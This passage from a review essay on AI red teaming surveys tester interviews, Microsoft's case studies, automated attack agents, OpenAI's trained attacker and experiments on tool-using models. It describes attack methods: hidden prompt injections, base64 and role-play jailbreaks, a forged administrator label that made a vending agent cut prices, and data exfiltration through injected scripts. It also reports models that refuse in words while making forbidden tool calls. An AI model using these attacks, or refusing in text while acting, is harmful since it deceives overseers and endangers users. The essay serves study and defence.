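Expert advice did not prevent every problem. Psychologists advised the therapy company, and there was nothing wrong with their questionnaires themselves. But many users were confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them the questions, and those who might have psychological problems were often impatient with long assessments, so the company shortened them. A psychologist who had only used the questionnaires in a clinic could hardly have predicted this, because the difficulty arose from the new setting.

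Many of these harms also involve no attacker. A product manager for a school system wanted testers to look for material that was "not good" for pupils, such as subtly misleading explanations. One of the contractors described a user survey suggesting that older people who receive false information even once from an AI weather or disaster service may never trust it again. They might then ignore a true warning. These problems involve no jailbreak or banned word, so a red team that imitates attackers or checks a list has no reason to look for them.

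The interviews are more useful for explaining how testers could miss such harms than for documenting cases. Ren and colleagues infer from the way companies organised the work that harms were discovered late, and don't trace a particular injury back to a test that should have caught it. Still, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found the same vagueness about users in a quite different sample, mostly academics, from eight countries. This agreement makes it less likely that the problem is limited to one company or country.

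Ren and colleagues recommend research with users, including malicious ones, and red teaming throughout development. Early testing makes design faults easier to correct and may also make managers less defensive, since they have less to lose. It can't replace late testing, because the product may still lack its final instructions, tools and permissions.

### The strain on testers

Most companies in the Chinese study offered their testers no formal psychological support. Testers comforted one another or kept quiet, and one felt he was adding to his colleagues' distress. The worst work involved images and video, especially labelling violent or pornographic material. Companies use those labels to train automatic tools that should eventually take over this work from people.

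An engineer described how her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Male testers had complained or left, and managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. Only two of the 17 participants were women, and this account comes mainly from her, so it is evidence only about her company. Ren and colleagues also found junior staff in weak positions elsewhere, including a government project where six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

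Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming can harm people in a way content moderation does not, because red teamers have to play the abuser and draw the material out of the model rather than look at what others have made. Playing that part may cause moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their beliefs. Pendse and colleagues also list nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep among the symptoms red teamers have reported.

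Their paper argues by analogy with other occupations, including acting, conflict photography and content moderation, and is not a new study of red teamers. Some of the analogies are informative. They cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93.1 per cent had moderate to severe distress. They also describe a virtual reality experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text, which fits the Chinese testers' complaints about images and video. But stress during an experiment is not the same as lasting illness, and the survey can't separate the effects of harmful content from those of low pay or long hours.

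There is little direct evidence. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content and interviewed 22, between June and August 2023. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming. Most of them also moderated or labelled content, and the four survey respondents and one interviewee who did only red teaming are too few to separate its effects from those of the other work. Pendse and colleagues note that testers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the task. This need not contradict more negative accounts, since spending an afternoon trying to get a chatbot to be rude is very different from spending months labelling violent images.

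*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still described such research as limited, especially on how the risk varies with the severity of the content. Employers therefore have almost no evidence on how many hours a tester can safely spend on each kind of material.

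That gap complicates the case for recruiting testers who resemble a product's users. *Dark and Bright Side* treats people who are the targets of stereotypes as experts, because they can recognise insults that others would overlook. The insults are also about them, so a company that recruits them to improve its tests may expose them to more harm than other testers face. Pendse and colleagues point out that OpenAI's guidance on outside red teaming calls for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Employees can at least ask for these, but volunteers in a public exercise get only what the organisers are willing to provide.

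## What working red teams and expert workshops report

Company red teams can see things that most of the people interviewed could not, such as which other systems a product can reach and how its owners fixed it. Some of these teams have published accounts of their work. The accounts can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because the teams choose which cases to publish and their employers often sell the products they test.

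Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations the team ran on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. It describes five in detail and a few more briefly. It doesn't report how many operations found a serious weakness, how many of those weaknesses were in the model rather than the software around it, or how many Microsoft fixed.

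### How Microsoft records a weakness

The team describes each case under five headings: the system (the model or application under test), the actor (the person the team imitates), the techniques (the steps of the attack), the weakness (whatever makes the attack possible) and the impact (the damage that follows). The table below applies these headings to an email-summarising assistant, which Bullwinkel and colleagues use to explain the scheme, and to two of their real cases.

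| | Email assistant (example) | Voice scam | Video application |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises a user's email | A leading language model | Application that processes uploaded video |
| Actor | Scammer | Scammer | Hostile user |
| Technique | Instruction hidden in an email | Jailbreak | Malicious video file |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | Too little safety training | A known flaw in an outdated component |
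| Impact | Stolen data or malware, depending on the link the assistant outputs | Lost money or a stolen identity | Access to internal resources |

These headings cover the attacker, harm and system required by the definition of a vulnerability. Because the scheme records weakness and impact separately, a team could list the same weakness for the public chatbot, the insurer and the office assistant, with a different impact for each.

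Ordinary users can also trigger failures. In one case the team imitated people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. In another, it asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the people by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it. Many testers in the interviews had no reason to look for these kinds of failure.

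The records have no heading for how likely an attack is to work, so two could look alike even if one attack works every time and the other once in a hundred attempts. The omission matters less for ordinary software, where the same input usually triggers the same bug. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't infer from one harmful reply how often the prompt will produce another, or which other prompts would do the same.

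### When the product decides the outcome

The video application relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a free video-processing program. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider trick a server into fetching things for them. The red team scanned the services the application used, then made a malicious video file and uploaded it. The server's reply contained details of internal resources that the user should not have been able to reach.

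Testing the model alone could not have found the flaw in FFmpeg, and retraining the model would not have fixed it. The application's owners installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation should also limit the damage from any undiscovered flaws in FFmpeg.

This flaw exposes the customer's data even though it had nothing to do with AI, as someone who thinks vulnerabilities belong mainly to models could point out. A video website without a language model could have had the same flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues give another example, in which outside researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens sent. Only a safer way of transmitting the replies could fix that.

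The voice scam depended on both the product and the model. In the prompt, the team wrote that nobody would be harmed and explained several persuasion tactics. It then connected the model to speech-to-text software and natural-sounding text-to-speech software, creating an automated caller that could hold a conversation.

This case is weaker evidence than the video application. It showed that someone could build such a caller, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no measurement of how many people it would fool. The record also lists only the language model as the system, although the scam needed the speech programs too. The scammer adds those programs himself, so no operator can remove them, and preventing the scam depends heavily on the model's refusals.

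Another operation combined several weaknesses. The team first used prompt injections in a language with little training text to learn which internal functions the application had. It then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions. Running the script sent private user data out of the system. Someone testing the model alone might have dismissed the first step as harmless, since knowing the functions' names is of little use without a way to run them.

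Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks, and that attacks developed against a model alone may not work on a finished product. Their cases are consistent with this, but none compares the same attack on the same model in two products. The cases therefore show that the product can determine whether an attack works, but not how often this happens.

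### Choosing what to test

No team can test everything, so Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the damage a product could do and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The possible damage depends on where the product is used. The same model poses much greater risks when summarising patient records than when helping someone write stories.

A model's vulnerabilities also depend on what it can do. Larger models can often read base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, so an attacker may be able to hide a request in it. A small model may not understand the encoded request, so testing it for this attack would probably waste time. Skill at following instructions can also be a weakness. The larger models in the Phi-3 family were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

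Microsoft's red team often succeeds with simple methods. Attacks that calculate the best string of characters usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. For example, one image-reading model usually refused illegal requests when the team typed them, but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as text on top of a picture.

At a workshop CSET held in December 2024, people from universities, government and companies discussed the same problem. In its account of the workshop, CSET notes that most exercises test a single model in isolation, understandably, given testers' limited time. CSET suggests including the services a product exchanges data with, such as a search engine, and releasing the product to a small group of users first so that red teamers can learn how people use it.

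CSET also suggests listing the few things a model is allowed to do, rather than everything it is not. This would suit the insurer's assistant, which only needs to discuss policies and claims, so testers could treat any other behaviour as a failure. It would help little with a public chatbot that people consult about almost anything.

The red team was also under pressure from the volume of work. It ran more than 80 operations in under four years, or about one every two and a half weeks, although some may have overlapped. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the number of new products made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores replies. It also lets testers repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works.

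Red-teaming results can go out of date quickly. CSET calls them a snapshot because they can change with the model, its safeguards or the people on the team. A finding needs a date and a version number, and a team that wants to track a product over time has to keep its old attacks and rerun them regularly.

### Expertise that teams lack

Microsoft's testers use language models to judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found these models less reliable for judging replies about medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They asked specialists to assess replies that neither the team nor a model could evaluate.

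The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft had done the later stage of training, which includes safety, only in English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. But all three have a lot of text online. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less text need further study, and that definitions of harm may also have to change for different political and cultural settings.

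In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* states that finding many of the most dangerous failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. This admission is more convincing because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a shortcoming.

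Through the alliance, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. It is also building a network of specialists who can join red-teaming operations in areas its own staff don't cover well.

The funding may be too small to support much work. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and if the other 17 gifts were the same size, the total would be $450,000. Since the gifts are unrestricted, laboratories can pursue questions that a product team would ignore, but Microsoft can't require them to test its products in Tamil or Swahili. The network of specialists could fill such gaps more directly. The announcement contains no findings, so it is evidence of what Microsoft thinks it lacks but doesn't yet show whether the alliance helps.

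*OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes how OpenAI also works with outside experts in particular fields to assess both models and the systems built around them. A medical expert can tell whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous, but checking whether the interface displays the intended warning requires access to the finished product.

### Hundreds of attacks in an afternoon

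Automation could help with the shortage of time. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent built by their employer, the security firm Dreadnode. An operator types a goal in plain English, and the agent chooses the attacks, writes and runs the code, and sorts the results.

The agent attacked Llama Scout, an open-weight model that Meta had released in April 2025, with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It used three automated methods that revise a prompt or conversation in response to the model's replies. It also varied the form of the requests, for example by translating them, encoding them in base64 or wrapping them in role play. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and nobody had to write any code.

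Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85 per cent, but only about 60 per cent of their attacks fully worked. Of the 674 attacks, 401 were full jailbreaks and 20 were partial ones, which together make 62 per cent. The model refused the other 253. The platform produced 573 findings, which is 85 per cent of 674, so at least 152 of them must have come from refusals. That is also the number of findings the platform rated low in severity.

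The agent made 7,727 trials, about 11 per attack, so even that figure is closer to a best-of-K rate than to the chance that a single prompt works. The rates for the three methods, 96 per cent for one and 100 per cent for the others, also cannot average to 85 per cent. They may be rates per goal instead of per attack, with one success enough for each goal.

The speed is still useful because a team could rerun the whole set after every update. The comparison between forms of request also helps developers. Undisguised attacks reportedly succeeded 80 per cent of the time and those in base64 75 per cent, while two kinds of role play always succeeded, so a developer could reasonably start with role play.

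But the agent tested Llama Scout through a hosting company's interface, and the goals concerned only what the model would write. The study did not test whether the model would misuse a tool, obey an instruction hidden in a customer's file or leak a document in a real product. Dreadnode's software includes attacks on tools and on groups of agents, but the case study didn't use them.

The claim that the agent turns weeks of work into hours also lacks a measured baseline. Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare the agent with expert testers, and they estimate that a comprehensive test would take days. They cite an earlier analysis of 214,271 attack attempts, which Pearce and Landers helped write. In that analysis, automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. This is some evidence for automation, though people who automate their attacks may also be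 more skilled.

Someone also has to read the results, and at ten minutes each, 573 findings would take one person about 95 hours. The judge gave its maximum score both to a working ransomware program and to a job advertisement with gendered language. The platform rated the advertisement one level lower because of its category, but whether it harms anyone depends on whether an employer publishes it, which the platform has no way to detect. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* similarly argues that the valuable skill becomes deciding which of several hundred findings is a real risk in a particular deployment.

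Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model directing the agent sometimes refused to set up a legitimate test because it classified the operator's aim as harmful. Models with strong safety training refused most on subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, and he said this was why the study used Kimi. An operator who doesn't notice these refusals may get far fewer results on the most serious risks than on milder ones such as rude job advertisements.

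Large developers can avoid this problem more easily. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT can run attacks with uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4, and OpenAI has used an internal model trained only to be helpful. An outside team usually has to find a capable public model that won't refuse the task, so it may get little use from the most cautious models.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

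OpenAI trained a model to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training this attacker against several defending models that learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when its prompt injection works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and finish their original task.

The rules give the attacker only the limited access a real outsider would have. The attacker may change either one thing the defender reads, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a small set of unprotected files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider couldn't reach, because otherwise the attacker would learn to cheat.

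Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more of the scenarios than the human competitors had. The researchers caution that this doesn't make it better at red teaming in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. The organisers had already chosen the applications and the attacker's goals, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that deciding which risks to pursue needs human judgement.

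Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, because the attacker had learned weaknesses particular to individual models. An operator who replaces only the model in a product may therefore remove some vulnerabilities and introduce others.

GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

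The attack used a forged label to make the message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. It worked because the model accepted the label and the product had no other check on who sent the message. If the surrounding software had verified the sender's identity and allowed only administrators to change prices, the forged label would probably have achieved nothing.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the finished model against GPT-Red. Fewer than 4 per cent of attacks succeeded in the competition scenarios. Wallace and colleagues point out that the test left out the protections around the model, so real attackers should do worse. However, an attacker with a different style might do better, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

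GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues held out GPT-Red's strongest attacks, several datasets and all agentic coding tasks, and the model resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of these attacks. It also resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, once a person had corrected one grading error. But the competitors had written those attacks for older models, and they might have found new ones if they had been able to adapt. An operator who reads only the 4 per cent figure could easily trust the model with too much.

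### Whether red teaming is for show

At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the remedies. Because the testers don't have to repair the faults they find, they have less reason to play them down, but the product may stay the same however well they test it. CSET likewise notes that red teaming measures security and does not improve it, although people often take a promise to red-team a model as an assurance that it will be safe.

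*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warned in 2024 that red teaming could become "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues say that an organisation has to track the problems found, decide which matter most, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new ones. Without that process, they regard red teaming as a performance. They don't expect an organisation to address every risk, but they expect it to know which ones it has accepted.

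They also want legal, policy and management staff to help question a project before anyone builds it. A team that attacks a finished office assistant can show that it forwards confidential mail, but by then it may be too late to ask whether the assistant needed to be able to send mail at all. They also complain that most testing is in English and that most AI experts ignore threats from insiders.

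Practitioners accept much of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that some scepticism about current red teaming is healthy, and Majumdar and colleagues cite them to support the complaint that testing focuses too much on models. Microsoft responds to the charge of narrowness by attacking whole products, as in the video case. This is a good response to that charge, but all five published cases concern systems that already existed, so it doesn't address the demand to ask questions earlier.

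Bullwinkel and colleagues answer the charge that red teaming is theatre by saying that nobody should promise safety. They think a determined attacker with enough resources can always break a system, and that the aim should be to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, as Microsoft did with Phi-3. This is a sensible standard, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how much harder the attacks became after each round.

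Participants of all backgrounds at the CSET workshop wanted more openness. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report could help attackers or expose proprietary data. CSET considers making developers liable for harm to encourage better testing, but notes that the harm from an AI system's output is hard to quantify and that liability may not make companies more open.

A company could publish less sensitive figures, such as how many serious weaknesses its team found, how many the product teams fixed and how many attacks still worked on a second attempt. OpenAI comes closest with GPT-Red, because it uses the attacks directly in training and tests the next model against new attacks, though the company is evaluating its own model. Microsoft describes the fix for only one of its five cases, the video application.

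## Experiments that give a chat model tools

Researchers can send a model the same harmful request twice, first as ordinary chat and then with tools that the model can call. This provides the controlled comparison that Microsoft's cases lack. If the model refuses in chat but makes an unsafe tool call, the weights alone can't explain the difference, because they didn't change.

Experiments of this kind began with browser agents. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, a web browser and 100 harmful tasks. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the agent attempted 98 of the tasks, although it had refused them in chat. But people had reworded the requests for the agent, so the browser may explain only part of the change.

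### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful and 384 benign requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request has three versions, for 2,304 prompts in all. The first is plain chat. The second gives the model five tools for the request's domain, which can, for example, place a trade, fetch a patient's record or change a grade. The third keeps the same tools and adds jailbreak-style pressure from the user.

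A language model decided whether each chat reply was a refusal, but the researchers wrote 20 fixed rules to check tool calls. A rule might fire when a call asks for protected health information, leaves the approval field empty or names an unapproved outside recipient. The rules fired on only 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of benign requests, so false alarms can explain only a little of the result. The software recorded the calls but never carried them out.

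The main measure is conditioned divergence. It takes the requests that a model refused in chat and gives the share that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools:

Δₘ = |{t ∈ T_R : unsafeₘ(t)}| / |T_R|

Here t is a request, T_R is the set of requests that the model refused in chat, and m is the version with tools, either normal or pressured. The vertical bars mean the number of requests in a set. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those, so its conditioned divergence is 150/289, or 0.519.

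The table gives the results for all five models without added pressure. The last column follows from the published rates by subtraction.

| Model (developer) | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests it refused in chat (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call, requests it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 43% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
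| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B (Cohere) | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, yet Qwen's conditioned divergence was more than twice Llama's. Comparing their chat refusal rates would not have revealed this difference. Chat refusals still carry some information, because every model made fewer unsafe calls on the requests it had refused than on the others, though the gap was small for Qwen.

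Llama's figures are less certain. Its unsafe-call rate is 29 per cent in the main results but between 45 and 61 per cent in later tests in the same study. The smaller samples in those tests can't explain such a wide gap.

Command-R has the lowest divergence partly because it seldom calls tools. It made a call on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40 per cent of benign requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama. An operator who picked Command-R for its low score would get an assistant that doesn't choose its calls well and often leaves its work undone.

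A model can also produce harmful text without calling a tool, and conditioned divergence does not count this harm. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page, and a tool to fetch the page. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 per cent of the requests, but it answered most of the others harmfully from its training, so 67.2 per cent of all its replies were harmful.

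Some of the divergence may not reflect a failure of safety training. A chatbot without access to patient records might decline to fetch one because it can't, and Gupta and colleagues count any reply that declines as a refusal. The models almost never refused the benign requests in chat, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because at least some of those requests, such as one to explain the public guidelines on asthma, need no access to anything.

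### What a system prompt can repair

Gupta and colleagues also ran each request under three system prompts: one that neutrally described the model's role, one that gave explicit safety reminders, and one that encouraged the use of tools. The table shows the conditioned divergence for each prompt, again when the user added no pressure.

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminders | Encourages tools |
|---|---|---|---|
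| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Command-R-7B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The safety reminders nearly eliminated Gemma's unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat, cutting the rate to 3 per cent. But if Gemma refused about as often under each prompt, that is only two or three unsafe calls out of roughly 80, so the true rate could easily be a few times higher. With the same reminders, Qwen still made an unsafe call on 39 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat, and Mistral's rate barely changed. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on its replacement.

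These results fit the view that vulnerability is a property of the whole system, since a few sentences from the operator changed Gemma's rate by a factor of eight. The weights still matter, because Qwen was the worst model under all three prompts and only the order of the others changed.

Pressure from the user had less effect than the system prompt did. User pressure raised Qwen's overall divergence from 0.52 to 0.66 and Mistral's from 0.29 to 0.35, did not change Llama's or Command-R's, and slightly lowered Gemma's. Plain requests already produced most of the unsafe calls, which a red team that tried only jailbreaks would miss.

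### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse a request in words and act on it in the same reply. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a user asked Gemma to fetch a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that this would violate privacy, but in the same turn it called the tool that fetches the record with an invented patient number and the option for protected information switched on.

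Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often this happens. In February 2026, they tested six commercial and open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and employment. Most of the 17,420 runs included a request for something forbidden, often with a jailbreak. The models had tools in every run, although Gupta and colleagues describe the study as a comparison between chat and tool use. Cartagena and Teixeira compared the final text of each run with the tool calls the model made during that run.

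Even with safety reminders in the system prompt, models refused in words but also attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate when the system prompt encouraged it to use tools. It attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words, or 79.3 per cent. Claude's rate under the same prompt was 7.2 per cent. A company that monitors only what its assistant writes could miss most of the forbidden calls that come with a refusal.

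Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The tools returned all their data regardless of the request, and in most of the six fields any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. A run would therefore count as a failure even if the model looked something up, saw that it was confidential and declined to pass it on. The harm in such a run depends on who can see the model's input and logs, but if the tool sends money, refusing after the call doesn't prevent the payment.

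Claude's advantage also came largely from avoiding tools. Under the neutral prompt, it attempted no forbidden call in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74 per cent of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. Command-R's score has the same weakness. Claude did, however, make no forbidden calls in 648 runs with legitimate requests.

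Cartagena and Teixeira then had separate software block forbidden calls and remove personal data from what the tools returned. They found no detectable change in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, but the experiment could only detect changes of at least 10 to 13 percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which personal data reached the user fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. An approval step in the office assistant would work similarly, reducing the damage without needing to change the model's behaviour.

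### Separating tools from wording

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the wording of the requests changes along with the tools. The chat version of a request doesn't mention tools, while the other versions name the tool the user wants. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole effect to the tools.

Rewording alone could plausibly make a model much less likely to refuse a harmful request. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that rewrote harmful requests as series of ordinary-looking software operations. Across 1,040 matched pairs, the refusal rate fell from 85.2 to 45.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 80.7 to 69.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the experiment changed the wording, an operator can't infer from these results what would happen if a user asked the same thing in the same words.

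Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used the same prompts with and without tools. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to make bank transfers under a rule that banned transfers over $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. The prompts were everyday requests, not attacks. With tools, Llama broke the rule in 63 per cent of the plainest cases and 85 per cent of those that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment.

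In chat, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly in chat, but their results show that Mistral's text broke the policy in 2 to 18 per cent of cases in three of the five categories. The study covers only one task and two older models, and advising someone to break a rule isn't quite the same failure as breaking it. Still, the study shows that the gap can appear without a change of wording.

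Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, split the change into steps. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test for agents, and kept each request the same but changed the instructions around it. First, they told eight open-weight models that they were agents who should use tools, but didn't show them any. This hardly affected refusals. Next, they showed the models the tools but told them to answer in ordinary prose. Finally, they told the models to carry out the request.

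By the last step, refusals had fallen by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94 to 10 per cent, while Gemma-4-12B's fell from 94 to 78 per cent. Showing the tools accounted for 35 to 88 per cent of the fall. When the researchers removed an instruction to make tool calls, which conflicted with the one to answer in prose, showing the tools accounted for 23 to 62 per cent. So part of the fall comes from the presence of tools and part from being told to use them. Some may also come from scoring, since a language model judged the chat replies and a program searched the other replies for tool calls.

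Refusals were also easier to break with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and ran an automated search for added text that would overcome the refusal. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and 20 to 25 per cent of those from the two Gemma-4 models. It broke none of the three models' refusals in chat. A red team that gives up on a request after failing in chat may therefore stop too early.

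### The format of the tool descriptions

Before a model can use a tool, the surrounding software has to describe the tool to it. The software usually does this with a schema, a block of structured text with brackets and named fields that gives the tool's name, purpose and required inputs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, argue that this format causes much of the added vulnerability in models given tools.

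In a similar comparison, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58 per cent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 per cent as an agent. To find out why, the researchers added the parts of an agent's input one at a time and measured how well they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

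Llama scored 0.927 as a chatbot and 0.933 with a description of its role added. Adding instructions on how to use tools lowered the score to 0.891, and adding the tool descriptions lowered it to 0.740. Prompt length wasn't the cause, because Llama still scored 0.916 with a chatbot prompt padded to about the same length. The scores of Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B also fell most when the tool descriptions were added. These results agree with those of Rodríguez and colleagues, who found that calling the model an agent made little difference until it was shown the tools.

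Pan and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions as plain text with the same meaning, and Llama's score rose from 0.740 to 0.885. When they kept the schema and replaced its meaningful words with invented ones, the score rose only to 0.776. They suggest that training on tool use teaches a model to associate the format with taking action, which could make it less likely to refuse.

However, the researchers built their scale from chat requests, so any input that looks more like chat may score better on it whether or not the model becomes safer. Their test of SafeKeep, a safeguard they built, is more convincing. The model first reads the request with plain-text tool descriptions and judges whether it is safe. Only requests it judges safe go on to the normal agent, which still uses the schema. Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8 to 70.6 per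 cent. A version that made the same check with the schema in place did worse, so the extra check alone doesn't explain the gain.

An operator can make this change without access to the weights, so people who build on closed models can use it. About three in ten harmful requests still get through, so dangerous tools would need a further safeguard.

### A weaker signal or a higher threshold

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful chat requests and subtracted the average for benign ones. The difference is a direction, and they used how far a new request's activations lie along it as a refusal signal.

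The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models and did not clearly change in Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). This suggests that tools weaken the signal and that the model then acts when it would otherwise have refused.

The researchers reset the signal to the strength it had for the matching chat request. This stopped only some of the unsafe calls, which suggests that the weaker signal is not the whole explanation. It stopped 13 per cent of Llama's unsafe calls, 20 per cent of Mistral's, 24 per cent of Qwen's and 34 per cent of Command-R's. It stopped 90 per cent of Gemma's, but Gemma had made only about 40. Most of the improvement came from the models making no call rather than a safer one. Of the calls they still made, 80 to 96 per cent were unsafe.

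Raising the signal further stopped more unsafe calls but also made the models less useful. At the strongest setting that still produced coherent text, Qwen's unsafe-call rate fell from 54 to 24 per cent, while its use of tools on benign requests fell from 66 to 48 per cent. A weaker setting worked better for Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27 to 17 per cent with no loss on benign requests. The signal therefore has some effect on whether a model acts, but very little on how safely it acts.

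The signal may not even be a clean measure of refusal. Removing it made Command-R refuse less, as expected, but made Qwen refuse more, from 78 to 94 per cent of harmful chat requests. A developer could use the signal as a warning, but the experiments give little reason to rely on it as a control.

Rodríguez and colleagues suggest instead that the model still detects harm but has a higher threshold for refusing. A scale built from chat requests still separated harmful requests from benign ones when the model had tools, with AUROC scores of 0.76 to 0.91. Adding tools shifted the activations along this scale, but no more than along random directions. This counts against the idea that tools specifically weaken the model's ability to detect harm.

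The difference was in how the models used the information. In chat, they refused even requests that registered as only mildly harmful, but with tools they complied until the harm score passed a much higher threshold. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusals were 43 to 98 percentage points more common in chat than with tools.

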